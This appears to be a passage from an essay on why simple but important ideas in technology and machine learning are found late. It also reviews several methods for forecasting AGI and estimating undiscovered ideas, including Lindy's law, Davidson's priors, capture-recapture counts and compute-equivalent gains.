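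The torpedo bat, a wooden baseball bat whose thickest part is closer to the hands than usual, became famous in the spring of 2025 after the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game. A woodworker could have made one in the nineteenth century. Recent measurements of where on the bat each player tends to hit the ball make it easier to choose where to put the extra wood, but a patient coach could have collected rough measurements long before. It is less clear that the idea was valuable, since the player who hit three of those home runs was using an ordinary bat.

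Bitcoin had a shorter delay and has a clearer list of prerequisites. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in a nine-page paper in 2008. Digital signatures dated from the 1970s and chains of timestamped records from 1991. Hashcash, a system for proving that a computer has done a demanding calculation, followed in 1997. Two proposals from 1998, b-money and bit gold, combined similar parts but left some problems unsolved. Bitcoin could therefore have been invented about 11 years earlier at most. Gwern's *Timing Technology* points out that earlier online currencies had failed or been shut down by governments, and says that nearly all the digital-currency enthusiasts who read Nakamoto's paper mocked it.

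### What causes the delays

People may miss simple ideas partly because they have little to gain from finding them. English manufacturers copied Kay's shuttle without paying him, and he lost much of his money suing them. A weaver who saw how inventors fared had little reason to spend evenings working on a better loom. AI companies have a strong reason to want a better learning algorithm, so this cause probably matters less for them, except where an idea would take years to pay off.

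An idea can look overdue when the tools it needed did not yet exist. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 for something much like the transistor, more than 20 years before Bell Labs filed its own. Potter says that Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one, because the materials of the time were not good enough. The bicycle needed hard roads as well as light metal and rubber, and IEEE Spectrum notes that there were not yet enough of those roads. An AI that found an algorithm requiring hardware that did not yet exist would still have to wait for that hardware.

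Knowledge can also be split between groups that don't talk to each other. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. Language models may help most with delays like this, since one model can learn from the literature of both groups.

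Some ideas show no visible progress until they suddenly work. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Engineers could measure how far each new plane flew in the meantime, so they did not give up. Someone developing a new learning algorithm may have no similar measure of progress.

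Trials may be too expensive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and the next working cable came eight years later. The idea was well known and the first cable had shown that it could work, but few people would pay for another trial. Grace attributes most of the delay to this lack of support. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts, put in much of his own money and kept forming new companies.

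People may also wrongly believe that an approach cannot work. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, which was a surprising material for a superconductor, and in 1987 a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. French chemists had published work on similar ceramics in 1985, but had not cooled their samples far enough to see the effect.

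Past failures can deter people from trying an idea, just as a discouraging theory can. Virtual reality had a long record of failed products when Palmer Luckey founded the headset company Oculus. Gwern quotes Luckey as saying that someone could have built the Oculus headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. Luckey is not a neutral judge of this. A language model trained on human writing may also learn which approaches people consider dead ends, and it may need prompting to try them again.

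### Three ideas from machine learning

Delays in noticing simple ideas are easier to check in machine learning because the field has changed so quickly. In a deep neural network, data pass through many layers in turn. Until 2015, adding more layers to an image classifier eventually made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft fixed this with residual connections, which add the input of a small group of layers to that group's output. If the layers compute F(x) from an input x, the network passes on x + F(x), so the layers only have to learn a correction to x. With this change, they trained a 152-layer network and won that year's best-known image-recognition contest.

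Researchers could have tried this years earlier. The change is a single addition, and its benefit also showed up on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in use since 2009. The experiment needed only a graphics card or two. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, already used a similar addition to carry information forward through time, and another group published a more complicated version for deep networks a few months before He's. The delay was probably three to six years, though few people before about 2012 were trying to train networks deep enough to have the problem.

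Researchers invented attention sooner after they needed it. In 2014 they built neural networks that translated a sentence by first compressing it into a fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Within months, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use every word of the original, with learned weights, as transformers now do. The arithmetic is a weighted average, and statisticians had used averages weighted by similarity since the 1960s.

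Google researchers took another three years to build the transformer itself, which dropped the older method of reading sentences one word at a time. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. A university group could probably have done this on the slower hardware of 2014 or 2015, so researchers didn't need more compute to show that the design worked, though they did need much larger models to show how useful it was.

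Step-by-step reasoning did need more compute before it could work. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solved many more word problems when the prompt included worked examples. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Later that year another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Someone who tried the same sentence on a model from 2018 would have concluded that it was useless. GPT-3, the first widely used model that was large enough, came out in mid-2020. Some of its users noticed the effect within months, and researchers studied it properly in under two years.

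These three delays are short compared with those of the flying shuttle or even the suitcase, which supports the view that people in a crowded field find simple ideas quickly. However, all three ideas improved systems that many people were already using, and a standard test showed the improvement at once. Byrnes's missing algorithm would have neither advantage. The case of step-by-step reasoning is also a reason to be cautious about negative results, because researchers may have abandoned other good ideas after trying them on models that were too small.

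### Sudden jumps in technology

If powerful simple ideas often went unnoticed for a long time, some should have caused sudden progress when someone found them. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers extended each past trend forward and calculated how many years early a new result had arrived. For example, suppose a measure had been growing by 2 a year and rose from 600 to 800 in the last five years. It made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a 95-year jump. The researchers called jumps of at least 10 years substantial and those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

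They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty trends had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message |
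| *Great Eastern*, a steamship, 1858 | size of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of travel |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon |
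| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | temperature of superconduction |

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. The researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged, mostly from encyclopedia articles, that 12 had a big jump, and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The guess of 4 also implies a rate of roughly 0.1% per year.

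Few of the ten events look like the late discovery of a simple idea. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted a giant ship. Grace suggests that the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worthwhile. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor comes closest to an important shallow idea. Its formula, YBa2Cu3O7, is short, a laboratory could make and test it cheaply, and the main obstacle was a mistaken belief.

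### What the low rate means for algorithms

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts applies this evidence to the claim that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It argues that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so simplicity alone is not a good reason to expect one. The group says it would change its mind given strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps come from new insights more often than from more of the same work.

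If the chance of a large jump is 0.1% per year, the chance of one within 25 years is about 2.5%. Twenty-five years is the outer end of Byrnes's estimate for the new paradigm. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that AI is a technology. Sempere goes higher for AI, giving a 30% chance that it will ever have a large, robust jump and, if it does, a chance of about 2% per year, but admits that this adjustment is not principled.

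The historical rate is only a weak guide to algorithms, partly because the size of a jump depends on how fast the field was already moving. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year. A tenfold improvement would then be a jump of just over three years, which is too small for AI Impacts to count. A thousandfold improvement would be a ten-year jump, and a 100-year jump would require an improvement of about 10^30. An algorithm could transform AI and still fall far short of a "large" jump, so the rarity of large jumps is weak evidence about whether such an algorithm exists.

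AI Impacts also examined only two trends in AI. Neither the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 nor the error rates in an image-recognition contest jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. The contest included AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, but the trend before it covered only two years. AlexNet also changed what researchers worked on far more than its score alone would suggest. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* argues that smooth curves can mislead in this way, because a few specialists may watch a number rise for years while everyone else is taken by surprise.

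Jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. By Grace's quick count, the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. If a new learning algorithm followed this pattern, its first result might be only modestly better than the best language model, and most of the gain would come from the variations that researchers tried next.

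## Counting the discoveries that remain

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, but that is weak evidence about how many useful ideas AI researchers are still missing. Several people have tried to estimate that number more directly, by extrapolating from a list of past discoveries, the time since the last big one, or the number of years people have spent trying to build AGI. Ecologists and software engineers also have a way to estimate how much remains undiscovered, based on how often separate searchers find the same thing.

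Most of the resulting forecasts are about AGI. They apply to Byrnes's missing learning algorithm only if AGI requires it, as he believes.

### Extrapolating from a list of insights

The Median Group, a small research group, built a forecasting model on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights. An insight here is a discovery that lets machines do more without using more resources, so a bigger data centre does not count. According to Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, the model uses a list of discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM. It fits a straight line to the running total since 1945 and assumes that researchers will keep finding insights at the same rate.

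The user then has to estimate what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found. If the line starts from zero and people have found a fraction f of the insights in T years, finding the rest will take T × (1/f − 1) more years. By 2026, T was 81. An estimate of 50% therefore gives a wait of 81 years, while 90% gives nine years and 10% gives 729.

The number of discoveries on the list does not appear in this formula because a longer list raises both the rate of discovery and the number of insights still to find, which cancel out. The list is useful for checking whether progress has been linear, but the forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about f.

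A user who does not want to choose a single fraction can use a Pareto distribution. The chance that AGI needs more than m times as many insights as people have found is then 1/m^a, where the user chooses the exponent a. A smaller exponent makes very large totals more likely. Epoch AI's review of the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with the chance reaching 50% only after the year 3000.

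An exponent of 0.2, with the forecast starting in about 2015, gives almost exactly these figures. That exponent implies a 63% chance that people have found less than a tenth of the necessary insights. With an exponent of 1, the same straight line gives 18% by 2030, 33% by 2050 and 55% by 2100. The list of past insights provides no reason to prefer one exponent over the other.

Epoch AI asked its staff how likely the assumptions and method of each of five forecasting models were to be essentially accurate. After scaling the answers to add up to 1, it gave the insights model a weight of 0.03. The highest weight, 0.50, went to a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the amount of computation in brains and in evolution.

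### Whether insights arrive at a steady rate

Epoch AI points out that progress may not follow the straight line. It could slow down if researchers have already found the easy insights, or speed up as the number of researchers grows.

The two effects could also roughly balance, but then each insight would require more and more research. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11.4% a year over two decades, according to the 2019 AI Index, which Tom Davidson cites in a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research. At that rate, the number of papers published each year grows almost ninefold in 20 years, so if insights arrived at a constant rate, researchers were writing almost nine times as many papers per insight by the end.

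One possible reason is the burden of knowledge, the amount a person must learn before adding anything new. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Charlie Harrison looked for signs of this burden in 5,186 technical papers published from 1983 to 2023 in 12 long-established journals and conferences. Harrison also looked at 1,422 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. Each had more than 15 citations, and most were from the last decade of that period. In both sets, the average numbers of authors and references per paper rose, more steeply on arXiv. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

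Papers may have more authors because no one person knows enough to do the work alone, or, as a commenter suggested, because universities now expect graduate students to publish more papers and collaborating more is one way to do so. Norms about how much to cite may have changed too. The commenter preferred to compare the number of papers with the number of researchers, and suspected that the number of papers had grown faster, which would make ideas look easier to find. But most papers contain no insight on the scale of the LSTM, so this comparison is flawed too. Harrison conceded that the original wording was "overly strong", but still thinks that the burden of knowledge is increasing. Harrison treats these papers as a small addition to other evidence, such as the age at which people innovate, how much they specialise, and similar trends in patents. Academic norms could not explain, for example,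 why inventors collaborate more on patents.

Even a real increase in the burden of knowledge would not show that AI research is running out of shallow ideas. A paper may cite 60 others but depend on only two. Residual connections appeared when the literature was already large, but they required little more than deep networks and the idea of adding two lists of numbers. The reference counts are better evidence of how much an average researcher reads than of how deep the remaining ideas are.

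Harrison also mentions that an AI able to read every relevant publication would not be held back in the same way. If the burden of knowledge keeps the line straight, it may bend once AI systems do much of the searching.

### How long until the next big idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if language models will never become AGI. He lists the landmarks that led to current language models, which are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers, 1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). He then asks how long people should expect to wait for another idea as big as the transformer, or one as big as deep learning.

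His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians and Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. To derive it, suppose that an era has lasted t years and will last T years in all. If we have no reason to think we are near its beginning or its end, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The era will last more than s further years if T is greater than t + s, which means that t/T is less than t/(t + s). The chance of this is t/(t + s).

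The chance of waiting longer than s is one half when s equals t, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. The chance of waiting longer than s is three quarters when s is a third of t, so there is a 25% chance that the wait will end by then. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally big idea within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance within about five years.

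Alexander defends the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers and reads that one last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect it to erupt within the hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. He applies the rule to the rapid improvement of AI, which he dates from 2019. After seven years, the chance that the trend will end within two more is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He admits he does not know what it means to assume such a distribution for AI.

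Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same formula from different assumptions. He assumes that the next big idea has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year, and that all values of this chance up to some maximum are equally plausible at first. Each year without the idea makes the high values less plausible, so the expected wait grows even though the idea has become no harder to find.

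The astrophysicist Richard Gott tested a version of the rule on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day he published a paper in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the ranges he had predicted with 95% confidence. But those ranges were wide, from 1/39 to 39 times a play's age on that day.

Ord also explains how Lindy's law can be right on average and still give terrible predictions. Suppose someone predicts each year that every living person will live as long again. Over everyone's lifetime, half of these predictions will be too low and half too high. Yet the rule gives a ten-year-old ten more years and an 80-year-old 80 more. Anyone who knows how long people usually live can do much better. Ord says Gott's argument depends on "knowing exactly nothing" about the thing in question.

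We know something about how often big ideas arrive in AI, because Alexander's list has several. If neural networks, the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer are all about equally big, the waits between them were roughly 12, 43 and 7 years. These waits are easy to include if we assume, as Ord does, that the rate of discovery is constant but unknown. If people have made n such discoveries in T years of looking, the chance of no further discovery in the next s years is (T/(T + s))^(n + 1). With n = 0, this is Lindy's law. With three discoveries in the 71 years since 1955, the 25% point moves from three years to just over five, and the median from 9 years to 13. For an idea as big as deep learning, with two discoveries in the same period, the 25% point moves from about five years to seven.

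These changes are small and don't alter Alexander's main conclusion. The choice of milestones can matter more. Someone who considers the reasoning models of 2024 as important as the transformer would restart the clock in that year and get a median wait of two years. Alexander's list also has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although the Median Group's list includes the LSTM and everything its compilers considered at least as important. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* includes "How do you define the thing?" among the objections to Lindy's law. This objection is serious for ideas because they have no natural size.

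AGI may also need more than one new idea. If ideas arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least k ideas within s years is (s/(t + s))^k. If AGI needs two more ideas as big as the transformer, the wait for a 25% chance of getting them grows from three years to nine, and if it needs three, to about 15. Alexander's argument is strongest for people who believe, as Byrnes does, that a single discovery is missing.

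Alexander considers whether later paradigms are harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones. He replies that growing fields usually gain enough researchers to keep the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will soon add to it, so he thinks Lindy's law gives an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm. He also expects that paradigm to become useful sooner after its discovery than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres.

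But he adds that companies will not risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stalls, he expects them to try existing proposals. This weakens the argument from waiting time, because nine years without an alternative is weak evidence that one is hard to find if few people have seriously looked since 2017. And if a good proposal already exists but nobody has tested it with enough compute, progress requires a larger experiment rather than a new idea.

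### What seventy years of failure imply

Lindy's law counts time from the last success. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and treats every year since as a failed attempt to build AGI. He asks what someone should believe if all they knew about AI was how much work had gone into it and that it had not yet produced AGI.

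The traditional way to estimate the chance of a first success is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for a similar problem, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. AGI research had gone 64 years without success by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 would be 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 20%. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for almost any ambitious research project.

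Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). The number v controls how quickly failures reduce the estimate, and he usually sets it to 1. With N = 300 and 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. If that year also fails, the chance for the following year is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 will fail is

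363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 16/379 chance of success, or about 4%.

Most of this pessimism comes from the first-trial probability of 1/300 rather than from the failures. Someone who started with that figure would have given 64 years of failure a probability of 82%, so the failures reduce the chance per year only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, 8.9% with 1/100, and 1.5% with 1/1000.

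Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Since the list leaves out fields that failed, he lowered the odds to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300. He also used an estimate by AI Impacts that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He considers the conjecture estimate his best data but his least relevant comparison, because developing AGI is not much like proving a theorem.

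A single missing algorithm may be more like an open mathematical conjecture. At a rate of 1 in 170 per year, the chance of finding it within 25 years is about 14%, compared with 2.5% at AI Impacts' rate for large jumps. Neither figure accounts for the 2026 proofs by AI, which searches much faster than people do.

### Counting work instead of years

Many more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so it seems odd to count each year as one attempt. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as an attempt. The number of researchers in an average American field grew by about 4.3% a year. He assumed that AI had grown by 11% a year, which gives about two and a half times as many attempts each year. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 160 years in an average field, and the next 16 as about 40. The same formula gives 40/499, or 8%.

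He then counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. The full report for Open Philanthropy gives the following chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from 2020:

| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
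| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. To reach it, Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built.

Compute has grown faster than in his cautious scenario, which assumed that by 2036 a training run would cost up to $100 million and each dollar would buy 100 times as much compute as in 2020. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $4.6 million, so the scenario implies a run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by 2036. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Because each attempt is a percentage increase in compute, about three quarters of the attempts he expected in 16 years had taken place in five.

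Counting compute makes sense if AI improves mainly because people train larger models. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that it has done so since 2020. But Byrnes thinks the missing algorithm might run on a single graphics card, in which case the size of the largest data centre has little to do with finding it. It would then be better to count the people working on alternatives to language models, whose number may have grown much more slowly than AI research as a whole.

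Davidson acknowledges that his method ignores any evidence about how close AI has come to the goal. Since 2020, language models have gone from GPT-3 to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, his method counts the six years since 2020 only as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370.

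Assuming a constant chance per year may not matter much. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must make several discoveries in sequence. In these models, the annual chance of success starts much lower, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, because by then only one discovery may be left. So nobody can tell from the record of failures alone whether researchers keep missing a shallow idea or are steadily approaching a deep one.

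### Estimating the unseen from repeated finds

An ecologist who traps butterflies for a season will catch some species many times and others only once. The forest probably contains many uncaught species if most of those caught turned up only once, and few if nearly all of them turned up repeatedly.

The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a simple formula in 1984. Let f1 be the number of species found exactly once and f2 the number found exactly twice. The estimated number of species nobody has found is f1²/(2 × f2). Suppose researchers working separately have found 100 results, 70 of them once, 20 twice and 10 more often. The formula gives 4,900/40, or about 122 unseen results, so the researchers have found less than half of the total.

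The formula is exact, on average, if every result is equally easy to find. Suppose there are N results and searchers find each one λ times on average, at random. Then N × e^−λ of them remain unseen, N × λ × e^−λ are found once, and N × λ² × e^−λ/2 are found twice. Putting the last two expressions into Chao's formula gives exactly N × e^−λ. When some results are easier to find than others, the formula's estimate is too low, so statisticians treat it as a minimum. That seems to be the case in the invented example, because if all its results were equally easy to find, only about four would have been found three or more times, but ten were.

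Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many flaws remain in a program. Dan Geer, a computer security specialist writing for USENIX (2015), traces the practice back at least to a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied whether parallel reviews of a design could reveal how many flaws all the reviewers had missed. The number matters for security policy because finding and fixing dangerous flaws one by one will eventually make a program safe if they are scarce, but each repair makes little difference if the supply is practically endless. Spring (2023), in *An analysis of how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain in information systems*, holds that both companies and governments should base their strategy on which of these is true.

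Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains a version of the method for two searchers. Suppose a company's own testers find 50 bugs, outsiders find 40, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders found a fifth of the testers' bugs. If their 40 bugs are also a fifth of all the bugs, there are 200 in total. The two groups found 80 between them, so 120 remain.

### Why the method is hard to use on ideas

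These uses are all about flaws in programs and not about undiscovered algorithms, but it is easy to try the formula on discoveries. Clancy's estimate was that 2 to 3% of scientific results have a simultaneous discoverer. Among Potter's roughly 190 major inventions, 72 had more than one effort that succeeded or came close. For software, Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, measured how often a second person reported a security flaw that someone had already found. The revised version of *Taking Stock* (2017) puts the rate at 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system. If every repeated find is exactly a second one, Chao's formula gives:

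| Record | Found once | Found twice | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scientific results | 975 | 25 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 software flaws | 873 | 127 | 3,000 |
| 190 major inventions | 118 | 72 | 97 |

Potter's inventions became famous, and famous problems attract many inventors, so we can't conclude that major inventions are nearly used up. Scientists also stop looking for a result once somebody has published it. An ecologist can catch the same species of butterfly twice, but a mathematician who has read a new proof will not then try to discover it. We therefore can't conclude that science has 19 missing results for every known one.

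Publication therefore inflates the number of results found only once, and the formula is very sensitive to that number. Suppose half of the 70 results found only once in the earlier example would have been found again if nobody had published them. Then 35 results would have been found once and 55 twice, and the estimate of unseen results would fall from 122 to 11.

Repairs have a similar effect in software, because nobody can rediscover a bug that no longer exists. Microsoft therefore counts fixed bugs separately from active ones. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. That could mean people were looking in the same places at the same time, or that the chance to rediscover a flaw soon disappeared.

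Searchers who resemble one another cause the opposite error. People who went to the same universities and read the same papers tend to find the same things, which makes the supply of ideas look smaller than it is. Ozment, who examined eight years of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, found that researchers who model flaw discovery often assume, without checking, that each discovery is independent of the others. Statisticians have tried to correct for the problem, as in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006), but to do so they need some idea of how similar the searchers are.

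AI could provide better data. A researcher could give 100 copies of a model the same open problem, prevent them from communicating, and count how many copies found each idea. No copy would stop because another had published first. From these counts, the researcher could estimate how many more ideas the model would find with more attempts. But the copies all have the same parameters, so if they keep finding the same 50 ideas, there may be only 50 to find, or the model may be unable to find others. Models from different companies would be a better test, though they have also learned from much of the same text.

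### Importance and ideas outside every list

A count also treats every idea as equal, although past insights in AI differ greatly in how much they improved the field. A field missing only three ideas could matter more to what AI can do than a field missing 10,000. The most important ideas may not resemble the rest, and the lists used by Alexander and the Median Group contain only ideas whose importance people had already recognised.

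Some ideas may also be out of reach for everyone now looking, because they use concepts that nobody has or look too unpromising to try. Similarly, an ecologist's trap on the ground will not catch butterflies that never leave the treetops. Suppose the example had another 10,000 results, besides the 122 unseen ones, that none of the searchers could find. They would still have found 70 results once, 20 twice and 10 more often, and the formula would still give 122.

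## How large the past ideas were and how much improvement is left

Researchers have tried to measure how much each new idea improved language models by working out how much computing power it saves. In one detailed study, the transformer accounts for most of the saving, but only in large models. How much improvement remains is far less certain, because most estimates start from the human brain, and nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

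### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a model needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain score, and a new training method cuts that to 50. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because the old one needs twice as much compute to reach the same score. The score is often the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

Some changes save more compute in large models than in small ones. Suppose an old method and a new one both reach a loss of 8 with one unit of compute, but halving the loss takes 100 times as much compute with the old method and only 10 times as much with the new one. The new method then needs a tenth as much compute as the old one to reach a loss of 4, and a hundredth as much to reach a loss of 2.

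| Loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A researcher who could afford only one unit of compute would conclude that the new method was useless. The method is the same in every row, and its advantage grows only because the models get larger. In general, if the loss falls in proportion to C^−a with the old method and C^−b with the new one, where C is the compute, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). In the table a/b is one half, so the gain is the square root of the old method's compute. Even if a/b is 0.8, the gain becomes 16 times as large when compute grows a millionfold. (These formulas leave out the part of the loss that no model could remove, since some words are impossible to predict.)

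### What the gains since 2012 consisted of

An earlier statistical study of published language models estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most features made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gave a total gain of 21.7 times. But the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, because the improvements partly overlapped.

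They then added estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested, such as better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The total was still only a factor of about 76, which left a further factor of 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, they trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A modern transformer and one with four older features improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so the newer features saved a roughly constant fraction of compute. The LSTM improved more slowly. The modern transformer's advantage over it was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a better one. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of a notable model in 2023, and got the following breakdown:

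| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each idea's share is its number of doublings divided by the total number. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and the transformer accounts for about 8.5 of them.

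A developer with a fixed amount of compute must balance model size against data, because training a larger model leaves compute for less text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the 2020 mistake lasted two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. The figure of 3.7 depends on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 advice and then the 2022 advice, which may not be true of many models.

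The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the first version of the study, none of the LSTM experiments used more than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers extended the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The first version put the total gain at 6,930, about twice the revised total. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might shrink the difference, since people have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. When the researchers made the difference in slope 25% larger or smaller, the two biggest changes still provided most of the gain, measured in doublings, so the transformer's large share is more reliable than the exact total.

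The study also shows how a field can appear to make rapid progress without any new ideas. If a developer trains the same modern transformer every year with a larger budget, its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. There is no such rise when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

### How a cheap experiment can miss a large idea

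An idea whose benefit grows with scale is easy to reject too early. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. The technique's inventors tested it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Many large models later depended on it.

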